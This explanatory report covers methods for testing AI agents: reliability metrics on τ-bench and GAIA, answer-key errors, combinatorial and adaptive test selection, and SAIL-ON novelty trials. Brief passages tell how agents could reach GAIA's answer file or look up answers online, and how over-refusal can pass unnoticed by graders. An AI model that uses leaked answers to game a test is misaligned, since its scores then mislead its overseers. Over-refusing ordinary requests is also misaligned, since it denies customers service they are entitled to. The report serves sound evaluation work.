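Automatic grading can miss the difference between a correct refusal and no response. *Veritas* (2026) examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. On these tasks, the automatic check cannot tell a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. A check on the conversation can, for instance by looking for the reason the agent gave the customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run as successful only if the database ends in the right state and written statements about the run are true. It also divides the tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act. An agent that refuses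 too readily will do well on the first group and badly on the second, which an average of the two would hide.

### A study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

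| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs passed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
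| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio, with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
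| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no constraint |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, among tasks that had any |

Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into calls with probability 0.2, renamed data fields, and changed date and time formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge whether the agent had broken any constraints and how serious its errors were.

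If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, then p̂ = 0.8, and the outcome consistency score for that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36. Three passes give 0.04, while five passes or five failures give 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes updates to the study, explains that the formula in an earlier draft gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected score still tends to overstate consistency when there are so few runs. An agent with an even chance of passing each time would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is 0.

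Evaluators should read outcome consistency alongside accuracy, because an agent can be consistently wrong. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.761 for this older model, but an accuracy of only 20.5%. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.829 and 79.5%.

The study found low outcome consistency in all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that an agent with 60% success on a single attempt may be only 25% consistent over repeated attempts. An airline using such an agent could give two customers with the same request different answers.

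Paraphrasing affected some models much more than others. Most recent models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools give an agent few ways to act on a misreading, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can end up running a completely different web search. If so, a bounded domain gives some protection against the effects of paraphrasing. However, the robustness score compares average accuracies and can hide changes in individual tasks. An agent that passes 20 of 26 tasks before paraphrasing and 20 afterwards gets a perfect robustness score, even though as many as 12 tasks may have changed result. A metamorphic test would compare the responses task by task.

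Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults and changed environments. The fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 implies, because in the published pseudocode the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent. The environment test covered changes such as renamed fields and new time formats, but not new database structures or tool versions. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle larger disruptions, and evaluations need to score recovery after a change separately.

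Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. An agent needs discrimination to decide which requests to hand over, because knowing that it gets 80% of requests right does not tell it which 20% it will get wrong. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 for discrimination, compared with 0.567 for its predecessor in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Guessing would give 0.5. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829 between the two models, and a single task going from three passes in five to five in five could cause a larger change.

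Newer models also broke fewer constraints. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds. GPT-5.5 still broke at least one constraint in about 6% of its airline tasks, according to the model grader. The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare, severe failure. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

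Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark. Their safety results depend on a model grader, other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics, and switching off random sampling may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. They also explain that classical reliability engineering needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and an operating profile, none of which exists for general-purpose agents. A team testing an agent for one domain can more easily supply these. The airline already has a definition of failure in its scoring table and operating conditions in its written domain, and it can estimate the profile from its logs.

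### Errors in the answer key

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Some had answers that contradicted the airline's policy or contained the wrong passenger details. Others had ambiguous requests, or dates in the past that made the requested action impossible. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks lists 13 agents with accuracies from 21.3% to 58.8%. Princeton's page for the 26 clean tasks lists accuracies from 32.1% to 83.1%.

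Removing tasks can also change how hard a benchmark is, so results on corrected tasks are better evidence of how the errors affected scores. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and added detail to unclear requests, which they had found in 31 of the 50 tasks. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 78.9% for GPT-5, from 51.3% to 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 49.3% to 58.5% for Qwen3-Thinking, an open-weight model. GPT-5 rose from last to first, so the original scores would have misled anyone choosing among the three.

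Errors in the answer key also distort other metrics. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when that answer is marked wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably on the clean tasks.

Corrections can also be disputed. One depends on the ambiguous clause about compensation for delays. If a delayed passenger keeps the booking, the original answer gives a $150 certificate, which fits the intended rule as *PolicyBank* reads it. The corrected answer follows the written clause and gives nothing. Only the policy's owner can settle such a question, so the airline should approve the answer key for its own agent.

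*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave language models the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The models looked for answers that conflicted with the policy or with the data the tools returned, and for requests with several reasonable interpretations. This can uncover correct responses that the key marks wrong, but it misses wrong responses that the key accepts because it checks only failed runs.

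An audit should therefore sample test cases regardless of their results. For *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for public-transport ticket kiosks, an independent annotator checked 50 cases covering all its transit systems and categories. The annotator confirmed all 38 routes, 36 of 38 fares and 49 of 50 outcomes. One of the disputed answers was definitely wrong, giving the fare for two adults when the case called for one adult.

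The agent must also have no access to the answer key. Researchers at Princeton found that agents working on GAIA could reach a file containing the answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths and look up copies of the answers online. The researchers closed all three routes before publishing their final results.

τ-bench itself has changed considerably. τ²-bench added a telecoms domain in June 2025, and Barres, one of its developers, dates the release of τ³-bench to March 2026. It includes voice conversations, tasks that require searching a knowledge base, and corrections to the older domains. *MAD-OPD* (2026) puts the number of airline and retail fixes in the repository at more than 75. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks on the first attempt. On the new knowledge tasks, GPT-5.2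 passed 25.5% on the first attempt and only 9.3% in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% on the first attempt by May 2026, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026).

Despite the revisions, *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single correct answer. Even a few such errors matter when the target failure rate is low. If the airline wants to show that its agent fails at most one request in 200, and one in 200 of the test's reference answers is wrong, a perfect agent would already be scored as failing as often as the target allows.

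## Choosing the test cases

The airline can now describe any request in its domain and score the response, but it can test only a small share of these requests. The choice of requests depends on whether it wants to test the agent in every kind of situation, estimate how often the agent fails in real use, or find the agent's weaknesses. Cases chosen for one of these purposes tend to work poorly for the others.

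Sampling from the operating profile suits estimating a failure rate, partition and combinatorial methods suit covering every kind of situation, and adaptive search suits finding failures. For example, customers who write in German to cancel a business ticket and give contradictory details might send one request in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 real requests would then probably contain none, but the estimate would still be sound because such requests hardly affect the failure rate. A test set meant to cover every kind of situation should still include one, and an adaptive search might run a hundred tests on such requests if the system failed the first.

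Software engineers have long separated directed testing, which looks for defects to fix, from operational testing, which draws cases from the operating profile to judge whether a system is ready. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to automated vehicles and warn that finding more defects may not make a system much safer. They cite Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

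Directed testing is not always better at finding defects than drawing tests from the operating profile. In a simple version of Zhao and colleagues' model, one fault causes failures in a share d of the requests in one class, and that class makes up a share P of real requests. If the team draws t tests from the operating profile, they all miss the fault with probability (1 − Pd)ᵗ. If it divides the tests equally among n classes, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^(t/n). Equal division is therefore more likely to find the fault when P is below 1/n, and less likely when P is above 1/n.

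Suppose the airline has 1,000 tests to cover 20 classes of request, and the agent fails 5% of requests in one class. If that class makes up 1% of real requests, sampling real requests at random has a 39% chance of exposing the fault, while dividing the tests equally among the classes has a 92% chance. If the class makes up 40% of real requests, random sampling is almost certain to expose the fault, while equal division still has a 92% chance.

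### Classes and boundaries

Partition testing starts by dividing each condition into classes of values that the system should treat alike. Most conditions in the airline's domain already have a few separate values, such as the three fare classes. The age of the seat data is continuous, so the airline splits it at ten minutes into fresh and stale. The tester then takes at least one value from each class, assuming that a system that handles one value correctly will handle the rest of the class correctly.

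Programmers often make mistakes where two classes meet, for example by writing "less than" instead of "at most". Boundary tests therefore use values on the dividing line and just either side of it. For the airline agent, these would be seat data aged 9 minutes 59 seconds, exactly 10 minutes, and 10 minutes 1 second, and tool outages around the five-minute limit. The technique also works on machine-learning software. Herbold and Haar derived basic crash tests for such software from equivalence classes and boundary values, in a study listed on the *Autonomous Systems* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

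A learned system can also change its behaviour at a point that no rule mentions. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 1,500 questions about images. It damaged the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Every original question therefore had 20 damaged images, 20 damaged questions and 400 combinations of the two.

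Testing only the strongest damage can miss failures that occur under milder damage. Wan and Wang examined the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly with no damage, with each single kind of damage, and with all 25 combinations at full strength. The models still got between 11% and 14% of these questions wrong under some weaker combination. In this experiment, the typing errors could fall in different places at different strengths, so stronger damage did not simply add to weaker damage. Tests of a learned system should therefore include values from the middle of each class as well as its edges.

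One case per class is also too few, because many different requests can fit even a full combination of the airline's six conditions. The airline should write several cases for each combination it tests and make them as different from one another as it can.

### Combining the conditions

Testing each value separately would miss a failure that occurs only when two values meet, such as a business ticket and a tool that is timing out. Combinatorial testing includes these meetings without running every full combination. If condition i has vᵢ values, the number of pairs is

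Σ vᵢvⱼ, over all i < j.

The airline's six conditions have 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 values, which makes 164 pairs and 706 triples of values from different conditions. Each test sets all six conditions, so it covers 15 pairs.

A covering array of strength t is a set of tests that includes every t-way combination at least once. The airline needs at least 20 tests to include every pair, because each of the five request types has to appear with each of the four languages. The array below includes every pair in 20 tests, compared with 1,080 for every full combination. Each cell is one test and lists the fare class, customer information, tools and policy version, in that order.

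| | English | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight change** | Basic economy, complete, working, old | Economy, contradictory, timing out, new | Business, missing, stale, old | Basic economy, complete, timing out, new |
| **Cabin change** | Economy, missing, timing out, new | Business, complete, stale, old | Basic economy, contradictory, working, new | Economy, missing, working, old |
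| **Baggage change** | Business, contradictory, stale, old | Basic economy, missing, working, new | Economy, complete, timing out, old | Business, contradictory, stale, new |
| **Correction of passenger details** | Basic economy, complete, timing out, new | Economy, contradictory, stale, old | Business, missing, working, new | Basic economy, complete, working, old |
| **Cancellation** | Economy, missing, working, old | Business, complete, timing out, new | Basic economy, contradictory, stale, old | Economy, missing, stale, new |

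Some pairs appear in only one test. For example, the Spanish cancellation is the only test that combines a business ticket with a tool that is timing out, so if the agent passes it by luck, the airline learns nothing about that pair. Running each test several times reduces this risk. The 20 tests include at most 400 of the 706 triples, and covering all 706 would take at least 60 tests.

The tester has to specify which combinations are impossible before building the array. If the airline had abolished basic economy when it introduced the new rules, four of the 20 tests would be impossible. Deleting them would also remove every test of a flight change in German, so the tester would need a new array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a computer system with four conditions. One rule reduces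 its 36 combinations to 34, and nine tests include every valid pair. Programs such as ACTS and PICT build these arrays automatically.

The number of tests saved grows with the number of conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* describes a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ full combinations. One tool needed 180 tests to include every pair of values, and the paper estimates that about 20,000 would include every 4-way combination.

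### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

A small covering array is worth using only if most failures depend on a few conditions. This is plausible in ordinary software because a line of code that makes a decision usually checks only one or two variables. A mistake in that line shows up whenever those variables take the values that trigger it, regardless of the other variables.

Kuhn and colleagues describe a review of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, of which 109 had enough detail to show what triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of these flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space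 1 spacecraft, where it exposed over 80% of two classes of flaw but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

*How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) plots ten sets of failure data, and none contains a failure that required more than six conditions. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations when strong assurance is necessary. The data include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain, so they may omit the most complex ones. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. A conversation with a customer is such a sequence, and the airline's six conditions do not record its order.

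Learned systems lack the coded decisions that make the rule plausible. NIST says that a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of input, and calls testing such systems an unsolved problem. It still recommends combinatorial methods for them, and cites a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode did not brake for a lorry. The crash involved a combination of four conditions: the lorry's white side, the bright sky behind it, its height and its angle to the car. This example shows that a 4-way failure can happen, but one crash is not enough to estimate how often failures require four or more conditions.

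In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four properties, including the digit and the density of the ink, and checked whether any pair of its values was absent from the training data. At a rotation of 30 degrees, accuracy was 76% on images whose pairs had all appeared in training and 51% on the rest. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

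New pairs therefore identified difficult images, but only because the researchers had chosen suitable properties. One property came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, and was the only one designed to change with rotation. In early experiments without it, overlap between the training and test pairs did not correlate with error. An array built from the wrong conditions can include every pair of them and still miss what makes a situation hard.

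*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) examines whether tests with one or two kinds of damage can predict results with three or four. Three kinds of damage with six severity levels each, counting no damage as a level, give 216 tests, of which 125 combine all three kinds. Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, on the results of the other 91. Across four image tasks and one language task, it predicted average accuracy over groups of tests with three or four kinds of damage with an error below 7%.

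This supports a weaker form of the interaction rule, in which small combinations explain most of the average loss of accuracy. An error of several percentage points is far too large for the airline, which wants to know whether its agent fails more than 0.5% of the time. An average also does not show which requests fail.

Wan and Wang looked at individual requests and found much less support for pairwise testing. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under each kind of damage alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one of the 400 combinations, even though fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. They treated the kind and strength of damage to the image and to the question as four conditions, which gave pairwise arrays of 25 tests. On average, these arrays found 53% of the affected questions for one model and 57% for the other. Random selection found about 43%, and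 starting with the strongest damage found 65% and 68%.

The failures often depended on a particular combination of all four conditions, and 25 tests cover only a sixteenth of those combinations. For a learned system, a pairwise array is therefore a good way to test every pair, but passing every test is weak evidence that the system has no failures. The airline could also test every three-way combination of the conditions that matter most, such as request type, fare class and policy version, which would take at least 30 tests.

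### Searching for failures

A search uses the results so far to choose the next test. Adaptive stress testing, which *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, looks for the most likely path to a failure in a simulator. Near mid-air collisions were the failures in that case. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

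maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where the s terms are the successive states of the simulator, the a terms are disturbances such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and E is the set of failures.

The search program chooses a disturbance at each step and receives a reward at the end of the run. The reward is higher for more likely disturbances, and a run without a failure incurs a penalty. The reward can also reflect how close a harmless run came to failing, measured for example by the distance between two aircraft. The program uses reinforcement learning or Monte Carlo tree search to improve its choices over many runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used the approach on a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help the airline compare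 a new version of its agent with the old one.

The search tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type again and again. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to correct both problems by adding domain knowledge to the reward, and found a larger and more varied set of failures. For the airline, using domain knowledge might mean giving no reward for a failure when even an experienced member of staff would have had no correct response.

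Bayesian search is useful when each test is expensive, because it needs fewer tests. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to estimate the chance of failure in untested situations and how uncertain each estimate is. The evaluator can then choose the next test where failure looks likely or where the estimate is most uncertain. A common choice of model is a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on nearby tested points and gives more uncertain predictions further away from them.

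In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) combined this with a language model. They tested AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images, and described each scene by one keyword from each of five categories: time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. This gave 1,440 combinations. A language-model agent picked a combination, and an image generator turned it into a scene. The program then animated the scene with recorded aircraft tracks, noted whether AirTrack failed, and updated five Gaussian processes, one for each category.

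The program overrode the agent's choice in a fraction ε of the steps. According to the published algorithm, it then picked the combination with the highest predicted chance of failure, weighted by how often that combination occurs in operation. According to the discussion of the results, however, it picked the most uncertain combination. The first rule concentrates tests around known failures, whereas the second spreads them out.

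Martin and colleagues first tried the method on a classifier of coloured digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour and deliberate gaps in the training data. The search found failures fastest when the data lacked a whole digit or a whole colour, and did worse when the data lacked ten random pairs. With AirTrack, using the Gaussian processes to override the agent found failures faster than overriding it at random, and many more than never overriding it. Letting the agent choose when to consult the Gaussian processes worked worse than either kind of override.

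The results are curves without failure counts, so they show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the saving. The trouble with random pairs probably comes from using a separate model for each category. A failure that requires both fog and mountains raises the predicted risk for every case with either one, because the models can't represent that the two must occur together. An airline whose agent fails mainly on combinations would need a single model of all the conditions.

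Even good search algorithms can cover the regions where a system fails poorly. Sorokin (2024) used two common search algorithms on an automated valet-parking system and a digit classifier, and found that they covered the failure regions no better than random testing. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing* (2023), covering arrays of strength 3 found every type of fault in a set of automated driving functions, while search and random testing missed some types in some experiments. The paper still describes search and combinatorial testing as complementary.

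### Why search results give no failure rate

Suppose a search runs 400 requests against the airline agent and 60 fail. The resulting 15% depends on the search as much as the agent, because a better search would have found more failures in the same agent. The failure rate weights each situation by π(s), its frequency in real use. A search favors situations where the agent is likely to fail, so situations appear in its tests in quite different proportions from real use.

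Covering arrays have the same problem because they give a pair that rarely occurs as much weight as one that occurs daily. One failure in 20 tests therefore does not mean that the agent fails 5% of customers. Zhao and colleagues point out that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage.

If the tester knows the probability g(s) with which the method picked each situation, weighting each result by π(s)/g(s) corrects for situations picked too often or too rarely. This technique, called importance sampling, works only if g(s) is above zero for every situation in which the agent might fail. An adaptive search changes its probabilities after every result and may never visit some situations, so the airline should use the failures the search finds to improve the agent and estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample.

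### Cases from records, people and generators

The most realistic cases come from records of operation. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports that developers of automated driving systems commonly build test scenarios from driving data. The airline can similarly draw requests from its logs and replay them with a simulated customer and a copy of the booking database. A random sample gives a representative test set, as long as the airline does not leave out conversations that are long, rude or hard to grade. However, logs do not include situations that have not happened yet.

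Past incidents are a good starting point for a search. If the agent once charged a customer twice after a timeout, the airline can repeat that case, then vary the fare, the language and the length of the outage to see how far the weakness extends. Old test results can also help decide which tests to run first. When Wan and Wang ordered the 400 combinations by how often other models had failed them, the first 25 tests found about 80% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with 53% to 57% for pairwise arrays. The airline could order the tests for version 5 by the failures of versions 1 to 4 if it kept those results in a comparable form.

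Staff know about odd cases that the logs record poorly, such as a family whose members share a surname and a date of birth. Experts can also guide an automated search. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) does this with states that experts consider critical. Experts tend to suggest dramatic cases, so their suggestions belong in the sweep and the search, not in the random sample.

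Language models can write test cases with little effort, but the results depend heavily on the instructions. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) had three models write tests for online services. Without guidance, the models produced valid inputs that did not test boundary conditions, though they did write realistic customer journeys, including attempts to check out without a shopping cart. When the prompts included examples, the three models together triggered 8 of 9 failure modes in one application. Sometimes all the models produced identical tests, so using more models does not guarantee more variety. The airline would do better to vary the prompt, asking once for boundary cases and once for customers with unusual stories.

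Simulators can generate cases by rule. Aurora, a self-driving company, describes in *Scaling simulation* how it filters its map for a type of location, then applies rules for manoeuvres, road users and traffic density to produce many variations. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro, another self-driving company, generated from a written description because its tests lacked one like it. The airline could do the same by listing the pairs missing from its logs and asking a language model to write a conversation for each. This fills gaps only in the conditions that the airline has listed.

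### Realism and duplicates

Generated cases can be impossible. AutoODD's 1,440 combinations include thunderstorms under clear skies, and an aircraft operator learns very little from a failure on one of these scenes. The airline should check each generated request against its domain rules, then ask staff to read a sample of generated and real requests without knowing which is which. If they can easily pick out the generated ones, the agent may be responding to something real customers never write.

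Changing an existing case may also alter its meaning, as some paraphrases in the Princeton study did. Wan and Wang's program never edited numbers, negations or question words. Two people then judged 300 of the altered questions and found the meaning intact in all of them.

Simulators add another source of error. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) note in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* that the same driving test can end differently in two simulators, or even in two runs of one simulator. Evaluators should therefore rerun a failed test, along with some similar tests that passed, before anyone tries to fix the failure. When Wan and Wang did this for the Qwen models, about 90% of the failures recurred and fewer than 1% of the passes became failures.

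Duplicates make a test set look larger than it is. Wan and Wang's plan had 661,500 inputs for each model, but only 384,069 were distinct, partly because a program that adds typing errors at random sometimes leaves a short question unchanged. Comparing the final inputs catches exact copies. Finding near copies, such as the same conversation with a different surname, requires a comparison of how similar the texts are or a person's judgement. The airline should remove duplicates from the sweep and the search but keep them in the random sample, because how often customers send the same request is part of the operating profile.

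### Dividing a budget for the airline agent

Suppose the airline can afford 2,000 test conversations before a release. It might divide them as follows.

| Purpose | Test cases | Runs of each | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise every kind of situation | 60 requests, three for each combination in the array | 5 | 300 |
| | 30 boundary requests, one for each of six boundary values and five request types | 5 | 150 |
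| Find failures | 400 requests that a search chooses, starting from incidents, staff suggestions and generated cases | 1 | 400 |
| | 30 requests to repeat, including suspected failures and similar passes | 5 | 150 |
| Estimate the failure rate | 1,000 requests drawn at random from recent logs | 1 | 1,000 |

The random sample takes half the budget because confirming a low failure rate requires many tests. If no more than one of 1,000 requests fails, the airline can support its claim of at most one failure in 200 with 95% confidence. The sweep needs far fewer cases, so they can be run repeatedly.

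The airline should run the sweep first, since it can expose a broken tool or a missing policy rule within a day, and then search for failures and fix what it finds. It should freeze the version and run the random sample only after that, and the developers must not have seen the sample. If the sample reveals a problem and they change the agent, the new version needs a fresh sample.

A smaller budget should be divided in different proportions. With only 500 conversations, even a perfect result on a random sample would not support the one-in-200 claim. The airline would learn more by using most of them for the sweep and the search, then launching with a person checking each booking change until it has enough real requests to estimate the rate.

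## Creating unfamiliar situations and scoring the response

The airline's 2,000 test conversations could include hardly any unfamiliar situations, because such situations are rare in its logs and staff tend to suggest cases that somebody has already thought of. To test how the agent handles unfamiliar situations, the airline has to create some, check that they are new, and keep them within the domain.

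### Making a situation new and checking that it is

An evaluator can make a situation new by holding out a condition. For example, the airline could remove every German cancellation from the development data, then test the agent on German cancellations. How new the test is depends on what the evaluator removes. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan a robot's actions. They used 34 starting states of each task for training and ten others for testing. The model had never started from the test states, but it had practised the same tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how it would handle a new task.

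Developers often know which conditions the evaluator has held out, and they can write a rule to handle them. The evaluator can prevent this with a hidden generator, a program that produces changed situations, if developers see neither the program nor its output before the test. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build a generator, using tasks based on the video game Angry Birds. It applies eight changes to each of five physical scenarios, such as rolling and falling objects. This gives 40 templates, and the program can produce unlimited variations of each. Applying every change to every scenario shows whether an agent copes with a change in general or only in one setting. Developers can study published templates, so an evaluator also needs some unpublished ones.

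A change can be new and still make no difference to the task. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines something as novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. The height of a lamp is novel for a robot vacuum cleaner but irrelevant to cleaning the floor. The evaluator therefore has to check both that the situation is new and that it affects what the system must do.

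The evaluator can check that the situation is new by searching the development data and the designers' list of cases for exact and near copies. This works poorly for a language model, because the airline probably cannot search the data its supplier used for training. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by using games whose hidden rules contradict common knowledge. In one game, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch instead of working hard. The airline could give its test booking system an equally unlikely quirk, but an agent that fails on it may still handle realistic quirks.

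Gamage and colleagues designed tasks that an agent cannot solve without dealing with the change. In their example, a bowling lane becomes slippery, and the player can only reach the pins by rolling the ball over the slippery surface. For the airline, renaming a field in the booking tool is a useful test only for requests that need that field.

### The SAIL-ON programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, developed a full method for such tests between 2019 and 2023 in its programme on the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that in earlier experiments the same people had often designed both the agent and the test, so the changes were not truly unexpected. In SAIL-ON, ten teams designed agents and six others evaluated them. The designers did not know what the changes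 would be or how the evaluators generated them. Each agent also had to work in several domains, including Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition.

The programme sorted changes into eight types. The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues, and the last column applies each type to the airline agent.

| Type of change | Chess example | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| **Objects** | The board has more columns | Booking references grow from six characters to seven |
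| **Agents** | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | A customer's own AI assistant writes the messages |
| **Actions** | The opponent takes longer over each move | Customers take an hour to answer each question |
| **Relations** | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | Two flights swap flight numbers |
| **Interactions** | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own | Moving one passenger's seat also moves the rest of the party |
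| **Environment** | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | The booking tool gives all times in UTC instead of local time |
| **Goals** | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | Customers want the flight with the lowest emissions, not the lowest price |
| **Events** | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay | Seats that customers give up return to sale an hour later |

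The types make a good checklist. For example, an evaluator who has thought only of new objects will notice that the test never changes how customers behave. The types don't show how often each kind of change occurs in real use.

In a SAIL-ON trial, the agent first works through a series of ordinary situations. The evaluators then introduce a change at a point the agent does not know in advance and keep it in place until the trial ends. A baseline system, trained on the same ordinary data but with no special means of handling change, goes through the same series. The evaluators repeat the trial many times with the change at different points, so an agent cannot do well by expecting it at a particular moment.

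An airline trial might consist of 100 requests. From the 31st onwards, the booking tool returns departure times in UTC, labelled as such, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The baseline system could be the version of the agent now in service. The first few requests after the change show how the agent reacts to a surprise, and the later ones show whether it learns. If the agent keeps no memory between conversations, it cannot learn from one request to the next, so its results should stay roughly level after the change.

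### Measuring detection and reaction

SAIL-ON scored detection with three metrics:

- **Correctly detected trials** is the share of trials in which the system reports a change after it happens and not before.
- **False positives** is the share of trials in which the system reports a change before there is one.
- **Detection delay** is the average number of situations between the change and the report, counting only correctly detected trials.

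Suppose the airline runs 40 trials. The agent reports the change correctly in 26, raises a false alarm in 6 and reports nothing in the other 8. Its correct detection rate is 0.65 and its false positive rate is 0.15. The delay covers only the 26 correct trials, so an agent that notices only the most obvious changes may have a very short delay.

The reaction metrics compare the tested system with the baseline system. If P is the rate of success at the task, then

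reaction performance = P(tested, after) / P(baseline, before)

share of post-change performance = P(tested, after) / [P(tested, after) + P(baseline, after)].

SAIL-ON calculated both measures over all the situations after the change and over the first tenth of them. It also calculated the share over the last tenth. A share of 0.5 means the two systems did equally well.

Suppose the baseline system wins 80% of its games before a change and 30% after it. The tested system wins 60% of its games after the change, including 35% of the first tenth of those games and 72% of the last tenth.

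| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reaction performance | 60 / 80 | 0.75 |
| Initial reaction performance | 35 / 80 | 0.44 |
| Overall share of post-change performance | 60 / (60 + 30) | 0.67 |
| Initial share, if the baseline system wins 30% throughout | 35 / (35 + 30) | 0.54 |
| Final share, on the same assumption | 72 / (72 + 30) | 0.71 |

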